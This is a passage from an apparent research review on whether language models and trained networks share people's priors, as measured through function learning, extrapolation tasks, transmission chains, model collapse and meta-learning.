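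To measure the prior directly, Coda-Forno and colleagues asked GPT-3 for outputs at 20 evenly spaced inputs before showing it any examples from the next machine. They sampled each answer from the model's output probabilities and added it to the prompt as if it were a real example. This produces a whole function sampled from the model's prior, much like a random curve from a Gaussian process. At first the functions rose and had positive values. After two machines they mostly fell and had negative values, and after three the intercepts had moved from around zero to around −100.

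GPT-3 therefore began with a preference similar to people's but gave it up after about ten examples. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, people's expectations also shifted over a series of curves. This complicates comparisons between people and language models because, as Coda-Forno and colleagues point out, psychologists usually give each participant many tasks in a row, while most tests of language models present each task in a fresh prompt.

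On the first machine, GPT-3 did as well as a Bayesian linear regression or slightly better. This was not a demanding test, because the regression's prior for the intercept was a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gave an intercept of −100 almost no probability.

### Error curves between two references

In *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners*, Voudouris, Akata and Schulz (2025) gave Meta's small Llama models up to 199 examples of functions drawn from Gaussian processes. The models made smaller errors on smoother functions, which the researchers compared to findings about people. This result is weak evidence that the models and people share a prior, because any learner that relies on neighboring examples will do better when neighboring values are alike.

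Akata and colleagues then ran a larger study with eleven models. Three were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, and the other eight were Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 3 to 70 billion weights.

They drew 200 functions from each of four kernels. Two were squared exponential kernels, which produce very smooth functions, and two were Matérn 1/2 kernels, which produce functions that are jagged at every scale. In a Matérn 1/2 kernel, the outputs for two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d/ℓ), where ℓ is the length scale. Each kind of kernel was used with length scales of 1 and 8. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 29, the outputs included noise, and the models predicted a new output after seeing between 0 and 49 examples.

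The researchers compared the models' errors with those of two baselines. One was a Gaussian process that used the kernel the function came from, so it should be hard to beat. The other repeated the output of the nearest example, which a model could do without learning anything about the function.

The Qwen models did much better than the nearest-neighbor rule and, with enough examples, usually came close to the Gaussian process. On functions with short length scales, they had smaller errors than the Gaussian process after a few examples. The two larger Qwen models did about equally well, and both did better than the smallest one.

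Among the other families, the Gemma models did fairly well. Of the Llama models, only the largest sometimes beat the nearest-neighbor rule, and the smallest gave answers far outside the range of the outputs. The Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger one did worse than the smaller.

### Do language models expect rough functions?

Akata and colleagues next asked which kernel best explains the models' answers. Given the examples in a prompt, each kernel predicts a bell curve for the next output, with some mean and a variance v. If the model's answer lies a distance r from that mean, its log-likelihood under the kernel is

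−½ log(2πv) − r² / 2v

A higher log-likelihood means the kernel makes the answer more probable. For functions with one input, the answers of all three Qwen models had the highest log-likelihood under the Matérn 1/2 kernel and the lowest under the squared exponential, even when the functions were smooth. The Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern. The Mistral models' answers were so improbable under every kernel that the researchers left them out.

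Akata and colleagues point out that rough kernels tend to score well whatever the predictor. A rough kernel gives more uncertain predictions for values between the examples, so its v is larger and it penalizes errors less. This may be why language models appear biased toward jagged functions, where people are biased toward smooth ones.

Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel predict the same mean, with variances of 0.002 and 0.1, and the model's answer is off by 0.3. The log-likelihood is −20.3 under the smooth kernel and −0.2 under the rough one, so the answer is much more probable under the rough kernel, although it is equally far from both predictions. When the researchers replaced the language models with Gaussian processes with known kernels, the answers of a squared exponential process were also more probable under the Matérn 1/2 kernel than under its own.

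To correct for this, they assumed the answers contain extra noise, estimated its variance from all the errors together, and added that same variance to every kernel's v. If the extra variance is 0.09 in the example above, the smooth kernel scores −0.22 and the rough one −0.33, so the rough kernel's large advantage disappears.

After this correction, the Qwen models' answers were more probable under the smoother kernels for some functions. Among squared exponential kernels, those with short length scales still explained the answers best. The models may therefore be biased toward functions that change over short distances, but the study does not establish that they are biased toward jagged ones.

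The best kernel also became smoother as the number of inputs increased, and with four inputs it was the squared exponential. Akata and colleagues suggest that the models adapt their expectations to the number of inputs. However, the differences with four inputs were tiny. The smallest Qwen model's log-likelihood per prediction was −0.75 under the squared exponential and −0.88 under Matérn 1/2. Examples lie far apart in four dimensions, so differences in v could explain much of this too.

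None of this contradicts the human preference for straight lines. The candidate kernels did not include a linear one, so such a preference could not have shown up as a linear kernel. Test inputs also came from the same range as the examples, so the models were mostly interpolating, whereas the clearest evidence about people comes from extrapolation.

### Shifting the bias by fine-tuning

Akata and colleagues also fine-tuned models on functions from the squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 8, under which the original models' answers had been least probable. They trained only a small set of added weights and compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes the correct number more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, and training favors those with smaller errors than the others.

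Both methods brought the errors closer to those of the Gaussian process. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the two smaller Qwen models' answers under the training kernel, before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps.

| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, smooth functions | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion weights, rough functions | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
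| 14 billion weights, smooth functions | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion weights, rough functions | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both moved the smaller model's answers on smooth functions strongly toward the training kernel. On rough functions, supervised fine-tuning made the answers less probable under that kernel, while reinforcement learning made them more probable. The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning partly memorizes its training data and reinforcement learning generalizes better. The larger model's answers on smooth functions changed much less, and supervised fine-tuning moved them slightly away from the training kernel.

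A higher log-likelihood may also mean only that the answers became more accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model, its answers became more probable under every kernel, probably because they were less noisy. Fine-tuning clearly changes how these models learn from a prompt, but it is harder to say how much of the change is in their prior about smoothness.

### People and models on the same items

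Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to a direct comparison. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) gave 131 people and five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same picture and the same questions. The picture shows a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right, and the task is to say which dot the line would hit if extended.

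The correct answer is the top dot, but only six people chose it. The average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. On a scale from 0 for the correct dot to 10 for the bottom one, people's average error was 4.2, and the models' averages ranged from 4.9 to 7.8. In one of the Qwen models, the researchers could read the correct dot from the image-processing part of the network to within about 0.7 dots, so the error seems to arise later in the network. Asking this model to reason about the picture or to ignore prior knowledge did not help.

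Watanabe and colleagues suggest that models pick up the bias from human descriptions of images. But the test used only one picture, and because the correct dot was at the top, every possible mistake was in the same direction as people's. Always choosing the middle dot would give an error of 5, close to the scores of three of the models. As the researchers say, future pictures should have the correct dot in the middle. The task also involves extending a visible line rather than working out a function from examples.

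Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperphantasia*, gave people and models the same four-choice puzzles about extending lines and the paths of thrown balls. On the hardest line puzzles, people were right 89% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 43%, though newer models may do better. Every puzzle had a correct answer, so these scores measure skill more than expectations.

Economists have rerun a human forecasting experiment on language models. In the original, people saw 40 past values of a random series and predicted what came next. Each value was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus noise. If ρ is 0.5, the long-run average is 0 and the last value is 10, the best forecast is 5. People tend to overreact and give a number closer to 10.

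*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that smaller models overreacted like people, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made near-optimal short-term forecasts but showed human-like biases in longer-term ones. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a language model overreacted most when past values had the least effect on later ones, as people had. Both studies followed procedures from human experiments but simulated new series, and the second gave the model text where people had seen a graph. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* compares a model's extrapolations with people's on a classic function-learning task, but that model is a network trained for the purpose, which a later section covers.

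### Wording, number formats and tools

A fair comparison would also have to settle which instructions to give, because they can change a model's predictions. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave several language models, including GPT-4o, the same few points with different instructions. Naming the correct type of function, such as a quadratic, moved the predictions toward the correct function, and naming a wrong type moved them away from it. A warning that many functions fit the points made GPT-4o's answers more varied, while an irrelevant warning about describing food had little effect. When given no points, some models still produced straight or steadily changing trends, even for inputs as large as 10,000.

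The results also depended on whether the models answered one input at a time or all inputs together. When GPT-4o gave all its answers in one list, each answer influenced the next, and the resulting curves were more coherent but less faithful to the original points. Coda-Forno and colleagues similarly fed answers back into the prompt, while Akata and colleagues asked for one answer at a time, so the two studies may have measured somewhat different things.

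Lei and Cooper also found that presenting the same points in a different order could change the final predictions, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel makes the same predictions for any order. A single prior cannot fully describe a learner whose conclusions depend on the order of the evidence.

The way numbers are written could also affect a model's predictions, because the model may split "30" and "30.00" into different pieces of text. Lei and Cooper avoided one such problem by asking for answers with the same number of decimals as the examples, but they did not test how much the format changes the predictions.

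Lei and Cooper, like Akata and colleagues, had the models answer with numbers alone, without reasoning step by step. Lei and Cooper found that models could not always describe the trends in their own numerical answers, so a model that first reasons in words might well extrapolate differently. Said and Fischer found a similar mismatch in their human participants, who typed values on a straight line but then picked a curved graph.

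If a model can write and run code, its extrapolation may depend mostly on the method it chooses. Given the five original examples, a model that fits a straight line will predict 100 for an input of 100, while one that uses a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel may predict far less. People with a spreadsheet would face the same choice, so people and models should have the same tools when their priors are compared.

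## Transmission chains run on language models

If a language model answers by sampling from a posterior, a chain of copies of it should reveal its in-context prior. In the best-known study, GPT-4's chains ended close to where chains of people had ended. The evidence that they agree on typical values is fairly good for everyday quantities such as lifespans. For coin flips, the similar results probably don't show a shared prior, because a model that merely repeated the proportion it had just seen would have produced the same result. Chains that retrain a network at every step measure what the network learns from the data through training, rather than its in-context prior.

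### Twelve steps with GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, using a version of GPT-4 from April 2024. They set the temperature to 1, so the computer drew each piece of text with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures favor the most probable text and would have made GPT-4 more like a maximizer.

For lifespans, the researchers' instructions described GPT-4 as an expert at predicting future events. In the prompt, they gave a man's current age and asked what age he might reach, with only a single number as the answer. In their example, the chain starts with a man of 20, and GPT-4 answers 65. The computer draws a new age at random between 1 and 65, gets 51, and asks again. GPT-4 answers 78. The next draw, between 1 and 78, is 32, and GPT-4 answers 89, so the computer draws the following age from between 1 and 89. As in the human version of the task,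 the random draw represents meeting a man at an arbitrary moment in his life.

Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the lifespan chains settled by the second step. Cake baking times took three steps, movie running times five and pharaohs' reigns eight. Poem lengths took ten and movie earnings eleven, which left almost no steps to confirm that those chains had settled.

### How close the match with people is

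The human distributions were available only as published graphs, so Zhu and Griffiths compared them with GPT-4's by eye. For all six everyday quantities, the peaks were in about the same place. GPT-4's distributions were often narrower, and the overall shapes sometimes differed.

People and GPT-4 differed most on pharaohs. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, probably because they have modern lifespans in mind, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate. But the instructions told GPT-4 that it was an expert on the reigns of pharaohs, and people were told nothing similar. Asking GPT-4 for an ordinary person's guess might have brought the answers closer together.

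The chains for causal strength gave GPT-4 the same story about proteins and genes that Yeung and Griffiths had used with people. Each set of data again covered 16 DNA fragments exposed to the protein and 16 unexposed ones. The protein could turn the gene on in some chains and off in others. If background causes turn the gene on with strength w₀ and the protein prevents this with strength w₁, the gene is on in an exposed fragment with probability w₀(1 − w₁). Twenty-five chains started from each of four points, and they settled after seven steps when the protein turned genes on and eight when it turned them off.

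The resulting distributions and those from four other cover stories looked much like the human ones. Zhu and Griffiths also collected new causal judgments from GPT-4 and tested which prior best predicted them. The table shows each prior's correlation with GPT-4's judgments and its typical error in points out of 100.

| Prior | Protein turns gene on | Protein turns gene off |
|---|---|---|
| All strengths equally likely | 0.85, error 21 | 0.72, error 26 |
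| Sparse and strong causes | 0.79, error 25 | 0.68, error 29 |
| Recovered from GPT-4's chains | 0.86, error 19 | 0.79, error 27 |

The recovered prior did best on three of the four measures, but its lead over the uniform prior was smaller than in the corresponding test with people.

When predicting coin flips, GPT-4 did the opposite of what people did. At each step, GPT-4 was told how many of ten flips had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The computer used that prediction to generate the next ten flips. By the end of the 12 steps, most predictions had moved close to 0 or 100 heads. Zhu and Griffiths point out that people's chains behaved similarly in Reali and Griffiths's experiment, but those chains were about two names for an object. When people in the same study predicted coin flips, nine of the ten chains moved toward an even split.

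### Repeating the data can look like a prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, asked why a language model would believe that nearly all coins always land on the same side. They suggested that it might have no such belief. Suppose that a model simply repeats the proportion it has seen, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. If ωᵢ is the number of heads among the N flips at step i, then

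ωᵢ ~ Binomial(N, ωᵢ₋₁ / N)

which means that each of the N new flips comes up heads with probability ωᵢ₋₁/N. If all N flips were heads, this probability is 1, and all the flips will be heads from then on. If none were, it is 0, and there will never be another head. These are the only two absorbing states, and random variation eventually takes every chain to one of them. For example, a chain with 9 heads in 10 has a 35% chance of reaching 10 at the next step (0.9¹⁰), after which it is stuck.

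How many chains end at each extreme follows from the average. The expected number of heads at any step is N × ωᵢ₋₁/N = ωᵢ₋₁, the number at the step before, so the average over many chains never changes. In the end every chain has either 0 or N heads, so if a share p of them has N, the average is pN. This must equal the starting average, which gives

p = ω₀ / N

If the chains start with 7 heads in 10 flips, 70% of them will end with all heads and 30% with all tails, and if they start with 5 heads, half will end at each extreme. An experimenter who mistook this final distribution for the model's prior would conclude that the prior gives fair coins almost no probability.

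Cui and Yu call this a "false prior". It could even hide the model's real prior. A maximizer whose prior is flat, with every possible bias of a coin equally likely, will always choose the observed proportion, because the bias that best explains the flips is then also the most probable one. Its chains would still end at the two extremes. Sampling at a temperature of 1 does not prevent this, because a model that gives the answer "70" a probability of 99% will nearly always produce 70. A prompt that requests one number may well lead a model to give its best estimate instead of a random draw from the plausible ones.

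Repeating the data would also push chains to the extremes fast enough to explain the original result. The product of the shares of heads and tails shrinks by a tenth on average at each step. After 12 steps, about 60% of chains that started from a fair coin would be stuck at all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths used starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.5, so their pooled results would have shown two roughly symmetrical peaks.

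### Which models passed

Cui and Yu tested models by starting chains from different values and comparing where the chains ended. If the final distribution depends on the starting value, the model is not sampling from a posterior. They used the original prompts at a temperature of 1 and started coin chains with between 0 and 10 heads. The table shows how six models from 2024 behaved.

| Model | Did the end depend on the start? | Where the coin chains ended |
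|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | yes | all heads or all tails, in the proportions that repeating the data predicts |
| GPT-4o | no | almost always all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | mostly no | as with GPT-4o, but avoiding all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | a bell curve around one half |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no | a bell curve around one half |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | mostly low shares of heads |

GPT-4o mini clearly failed, and the two Claude models and Llama passed. None of the three that passed had the two peaks that Zhu and Griffiths found. The Claude models' bell curves are closest to how people treat coins.

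The test can miss a problem, as it did with GPT-4o. The model's chains ended in the same place from every start, but Cui and Yu do not conclude that its prior is that coins always land heads. GPT-4o avoided predicting 0 heads, even after seeing none, so chains could leave that extreme but could not leave all heads. Otherwise it seems to have mostly repeated the data, and its slight bias against one answer was enough to decide the outcome of nearly every chain.

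All the models passed the lifespan test. A model that only repeated the data would have predicted that the man dies at his current age, the answer that makes the observed age most probable. Its predictions would then have halved on average at each step and soon reached early childhood. None of the models did this, so their answers must have drawn on prior information about human lifespans.

### What survives of the original results

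Cui and Yu did not prove that the version of GPT-4 used by Zhu and Griffiths repeated the data, because they did not test that version. But repeating the data explains its coin results at least as well as a prior does, and the human coin chains gave the opposite result. A single prompt that showed 3 heads in 10 flips and asked for a prediction for 100 would have been more informative, because someone with the prior that Reali and Griffiths recovered would predict about 50 heads, while a model that repeats the data would predict 30.

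The typical lifespan in GPT-4's chains probably reflects what the model expects, but the narrow spread may not. Suppose a model answers 78 for every man up to the age of 70 and adds eight years to the age of anyone older. Its chains would pass Cui and Yu's test, and nearly nine in ten of its answers would be 78, however much it knew about the variation in human lifespans. This could be why GPT-4's distributions were often narrower than people's. Researchers could check by asking the model about a man of 30 many times. If it is a sampler with a realistic prior, its answers should vary about as much as the ages at which men who reach 30 die. The chains for the other five everyday quantities have a similar design, so their peaks probably reflect the model's expectations too, though Cui and Yu tested only lifespans.

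The causal results are harder to judge. If all 16 exposed fragments have the gene on, the best-fitting strength is 100%, so the next 16 exposed fragments will all be on too. An estimate of zero is much less stable, because when the background has intermediate strength, random variation will soon make the protein appear to have an effect. A model that only calculated the best-fitting strengths would therefore also drift toward strong causes, even without a prior favoring them. The new judgments are some evidence that GPT-4 has such a prior, but the evidence is weak because the correlation is 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior.

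Zhu and Griffiths also used chains to ask GPT-4 about events that have not happened. One prompt gave a year by which AI reaches human level and asked when it might surpass people in all areas. The computer then drew a year between 2024 and GPT-4's answer for the next prompt. The median answer for superhuman AI was 2042. Similar chains gave medians of 2045 for zero carbon emissions, based on a year for fully renewable energy, and 2050 for a Mars colony, based on a year for a Moon colony.

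These dates are not good evidence of GPT-4's prior, because the theorem requires the computer to generate data the way the model assumes they arise. We may meet a man at any age, but few people would think human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year before superhuman AI. GPT-4 may have simply added a typical delay to the date in the prompt. A model that always added nine and a half years would produce a chain with a median of 2042, even if it contained no information about when either would happen. Adding about 11 and 14 years would produce the other two medians.

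### Chains over colors and sentences

Other chains with fixed weights measure what a model expects without giving it data to explain. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, asked GPT-4 about the colors of six things, including strawberries, grass and eggshells. GPT-4 saw two colors, each written as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness, and chose the better match. The chosen color then competed with a new one. If the model chooses a new color x′ over the current color x with probability

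p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x))

the colors it keeps will eventually follow the distribution p. In another version, GPT-4 saw two of the three numbers and filled in the missing one. These chains usually settled within ten steps, much faster than the chains of choices.

The chains of choices came closest to human color distributions for most of the objects, and did better than asking GPT-4 directly for a color. The distance was still large, ranging from 0.81 for lavender to 0.98 for grass on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The most typical colors agreed better than the full distributions did.

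The method exaggerates the distance because Zhu and colleagues divided the color space into 1,800 cells and compared chains of only 500 samples. Even two chains drawn from the same distribution would have left many different cells empty. In addition, people saw the colors and adjusted them with a slider, while GPT-4 worked only with numbers. Each step of the human chains also averaged five people's answers, which narrows the distribution.

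Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, studied the prior over whole sentences in BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The researchers hid one randomly chosen word or word fragment of a sentence, sampled a replacement from BERT's predictions, and repeated this many thousands of times. The random choice of position matters because BERT's predictions for different positions may be inconsistent with one another, so if the chain visited positions in a fixed order, the final distribution could depend on that order.

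Some chains got stuck on phrases such as "Papua New Guinea", where any two of the words almost determine the third. The researchers therefore gave each chain a 0.001 probability of restarting from a blank sentence in each round. They also discarded the first 1,000 rounds and kept one sentence every 500 rounds after that.

The sentences resembled BERT's training text. Word frequency rankings in the two correlated at 0.75, and at 0.83 for words that came up more than ten times. But BERT produced slightly too many nouns, too few verbs and prepositions, and somewhat simpler sentences. Yamakoshi and colleagues had 1,016 people rate sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Short sentences from the chains scored about 10 points lower than sentences from Wikipedia, and longer ones did worse. People found "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters" unnatural, for example.

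These chains suggest that a trained model's expectations come mostly from its training text, with some bias toward simplicity. A model could match people on many such measures because people wrote that text. The chains cover only sentences of a fixed length, and BERT is far less capable than current models.

Researchers have also had language models pass on whole texts. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) started chains with human-written texts and looked for attractors, stable forms that many different starting texts converge on. An attractor is not necessarily a prior, because a model that elaborates on a story is not inferring what produced it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes that earlier studies of language-model chains had not measured how well knowledge of a task survives for tasks whose correct rules are known to researchers.

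### Languages shared by people and models

Artificial languages allow a more direct comparison, because people and models can learn the same one. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave both a language with random words, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, color and number. After learning 15 words, two partners played a game in which one named a picture and the other had to pick it out from four. Both could change the words as they played. Fifteen pairs were two people, 15 were two models, and 15 were a person and a model. The model was Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was given the vocabulary in its prompt.

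All three kinds of pair learned to communicate, but their languages differed. In the final test, 84% of the words in the human pairs' languages were unique, compared with 62% in the models' languages. The models also used longer words and a more fixed order of word parts. The mixed pairs' languages were more like those of the human pairs. By the last round, mixed pairs picked the right picture 66% of the time, compared with 80% for human pairs.

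Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the human-like languages of mixed pairs to the models' greater flexibility as partners. This fits the results of Navarro and colleagues' chains, where learners with strong priors had more influence than learners who yielded easily. It also means that a model can adapt to people's preferences without sharing them. A researcher who saw only the mixed pairs could easily have missed that the models' preferences differed from people's.

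Some of the difference between people and models may come from memory. Before the game, people reproduced 10% of the words they had learned, compared with 45% for the models, which had the correct words in front of them. The models were also maximizers, meaning they always gave their most probable answer. Because the same two partners kept talking to each other, the final language reflects the demands of communication as well as what learners expect.

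An earlier study with language models, *Searching for Structure* (2024), ran six chains of eight generations each. Each generation learned only some of the previous generation's words. One language had largely systematic endings, with "-pepi" for two objects and "-pitite" for three. But it used "ginupepi" for two objects of the same shape whether they were orange, green or blue. The language had become more regular but had lost the distinction between these colors, as also happens in human chains when speakers don't need to be understood.

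### Chains that retrain the network

In all the chains described so far, the model's weights stay fixed, so the final state can reflect the in-context prior. In a retraining chain, each network's output becomes the next network's training data, and the final state reflects the training bias instead.

The clearest retraining chains use small networks that start from random weights. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes several experiments on words such as "many" and "few", which linguists call monotone. If many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. With "few", the inference goes in the opposite direction, from bikes to heavy bikes. "An even number of" is not monotone because it supports neither inference, and no known language seems to have a simple word for such a meaning.

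Networks learned the monotone "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", although nobody had designed them to favor monotone meanings. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik then ran chains of 300 generations, with ten small networks in each generation. Every network learned a meaning from the true-or-false judgments of a network in the previous generation. The chains started with random meanings, which are rarely close to monotone, but in many chains the meanings became almost completely monotone.

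The result depended on how many examples each network saw, so either these networks are not samplers with a shared prior, or some chains had not settled even after 300 generations. The chains therefore show the direction of the networks' bias better than its strength. People seem to be biased in the same direction. In a large experiment that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite, adults learned "at least 3" better than "between 3 and 6" or "an even number".

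Retraining large language models on model output usually makes their output poorer and less varied, which researchers call model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, interpreted this as iterated learning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 passages of text, had each model write 50,000 new passages, and used those to train the next generation, for ten generations. They always fine-tuned the original model instead of the previous generation's model, so every learner in a chain began with the same biases and only the data changed.

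Rare forms disappeared first. The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62% to 87%. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" within three generations, but "went" mostly survived. Guo and colleagues found that the relationship between frequency and loss closely matched a curve from earlier research on people (R² = 0.94).

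Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar forms. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31. When the chain started with artificially regular text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. Keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation made little difference. But when another model selected the 70% that best conveyed their content, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations. This agrees with human experiments in which languages stay both structured and expressive only if people must use them to communicate.

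The scores were still falling when the chains ended, so the similar final scores of 0.31 and 0.33 don't show that the chains had reached the models' prior. The sampling method also favored common forms, because it used a temperature of 0.8 and considered only the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability. These settings would have made rare forms rarer even if training had introduced no bias. Fine-tuning also started from models that had already learned from large amounts of human text. Their tendency to regularize verbs the way people do may therefore come partly from people, whereas the small networks' preference for monotone meanings cannot.

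## Training networks to have human-like priors

A researcher can give a network a prior by training it on many small learning tasks. If most of the tasks involve rising lines, the network comes to expect rising lines. Networks trained on realistic tasks, even without human answers in the training data, extrapolate and categorize more like people than some networks with hand-made priors do. But most tests have used problems similar to the training tasks, and results on less similar problems are mixed.

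### How training on many tasks installs a prior

Researchers call this method meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn. Suppose a researcher wants a network to expect lines through zero with a slope of about 1. The training goes as follows:

1. Draw a slope b from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.
2. Generate examples in which y is bx plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.
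3. Show the network some of the examples and a new input, and have it give a probability distribution for the output.
4. Adjust the weights to make the correct output more probable.
5. Start again with a new slope.

After many tasks, the researcher freezes the weights. The network can now learn a new line from examples in its input, through in-context learning.

Suppose it sees one example, with input 10 and output 30. The example suggests a slope of 3, but with this much noise it is weak evidence. Bayes' rule averages the expected slope and the observed one, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The weights are 4 and 1, so the estimate is

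(4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4

and the prediction at an input of 100 is 140. A well-trained network should give nearly the same answer, because 1.4 is the average slope of the training tasks that produced such an example. If the training slopes had centered on −1, the same network would predict −20.

The earlier choice between two functions shows why this works. Suppose 90% of the training tasks use the line y = x and 10% use the function that goes flat at 70. After examples between 30 and 70, the network gives some probability q to an output of 100 at an input of 100. Training rewards the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which on average is

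0.9 log q + 0.1 log(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.9, the posterior probability of the line. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) explain the general result in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*. On average over the training tasks, no predictions score better than those of Bayes' rule with the distribution of tasks as the prior. A real network only approximates these predictions. It has to be large enough, and training has to find good weights. No known theorem guarantees that training will find them, but networks often come close in practice.

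The result also provides little information about examples that training almost never produces. If the network above is given an input of 10 with an output of 300, Bayes' rule gives a slope of 6.8 and a prediction of 680. But hardly any training task would contain such an example, so training has barely shaped the network's answer, which depends mostly on the network's training bias.

### Priors from realistic tasks

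Jagadish and colleagues tested whether training on realistic tasks alone would give a network human-like priors. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, they had the language model Claude 2 write about 10,000 function-learning tasks. Claude first named pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then wrote 20 pairs of plausible values for each. The researchers trained a small transformer on these tasks and called the method Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI).

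A line best described about 75% of the tasks, an exponential curve 12%, a quadratic 7% and a wave 6%. Most of the lines rose and had intercepts near zero, much like the lines people expect. The intercepts may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data, since rescaling inputs and outputs to the same range turns every exact rising line into y = x.

ERMI reproduced five known regularities in how people learn functions. For example, its average error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones, and it did worse on waves than on other functions. One of the five regularities is that people learn rising lines faster than rising curves, but the researchers report learning speeds for rising and falling lines instead. Any network trained mainly on rising lines would probably produce most of these results, so comparisons with people's actual answers are more informative.

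In Kwantes and Neal's experiment on extrapolating a line, ERMI, like people, gave answers that were too low outside the training range, especially at the low end. Another comparison used the curves that students drew through scatterplots for Little and colleagues. Beyond the data, ERMI's mean squared error was 0.0223, compared with 0.0424 for a network trained on functions from a hand-made prior. On a graph two units high, these are typical errors of about 0.15 and 0.21. Between the data points, ERMI's mean squared error was 0.0171 and the other network's was 0.0256.

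The hand-made prior was not a strong baseline. The scatterplots included quadratics and cubics, but the prior used the 2015 proportions of Lucas and colleagues, which give quadratics about 1% of the probability and other smooth curves about 0.1%. ERMI is also limited, because it describes each answer with a single bell curve, which cannot represent separate clusters of answers like those people gave in the V task.

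For category learning, Jagadish and colleagues trained other networks on tasks such as telling healthy from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein. On Shepard's six types of category, the order of difficulty was the same for ERMI as for people. ERMI's error rates were also much closer to people's (a mean squared error of 0.03) than those of a network trained only on categories with a straight boundary (0.26). But that network was at a disadvantage, because no straight boundary can separate the groups in type II. In a comparison of six models, ERMI best explained the individual choices of an estimated 43% of people, and an older Bayesian model best explained those of 41%.

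In another experiment, people learned to categorize nine objects and then sorted seven new ones. ERMI's choices matched the majority's on six of the new objects. For the seventh, which most people put in category B, ERMI did not favor any category.

ERMI's training data included no human answers to such tasks. Jagadish and colleagues conclude that much of human learning may reflect adaptation to the environment. If so, a network could come to share people's priors by learning from the same kinds of problems, without imitating people.

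However, Claude knows the environment mostly through human writing. The prompt said that a psychologist needed data for a function-learning experiment and that the output "should be predictable" from the input, so Claude may have written the tidy rising lines that people expect to see. The researchers found similar patterns in 60 real data sets, which makes this less likely, though people also choose which data to collect. Training on realistic tasks does seem to matter, because language models that took the tests themselves predicted people less well than ERMI did.

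### Distilling a prior for language

ERMI's training gives it an in-context prior. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) instead changes a network's training bias by choosing the weights from which later training starts. For each task, a temporary copy of the network is trained on some examples and tested on others. MAML then adjusts the original network's weights so that the next copy would do better. According to *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026), a network with such starting weights can sometimes learn a function in a single training step, while an ordinary network may need hundreds or thousands.

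McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a neural network. The Bayesian model defined artificial languages by combining simple operations, such as repetition, and gave higher probability to languages that needed fewer of them. One simple language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. After training on languages drawn from this prior, the network learned 56 new ones from almost as few examples as a Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. The network with the transferred prior took at most two and a half minutes to learn each language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

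McCoy and Griffiths tested both networks on English, which was outside the family of training tasks, by training them on 8.5 million words that parents had said to children. With all the data, the distilled prior barely improved next-word prediction, lowering perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67 (lower is better). With a small network and one thirty-second of the data, perplexity fell more, from 57.4 to 51.2.

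The prior also helped with nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room", which resemble the repetition in the artificial languages. On one grammar test, accuracy on the questions that didn't involve nesting was 73.3% with the prior and 73.2% without it. The prior therefore helped with English mainly where English resembled the artificial languages.

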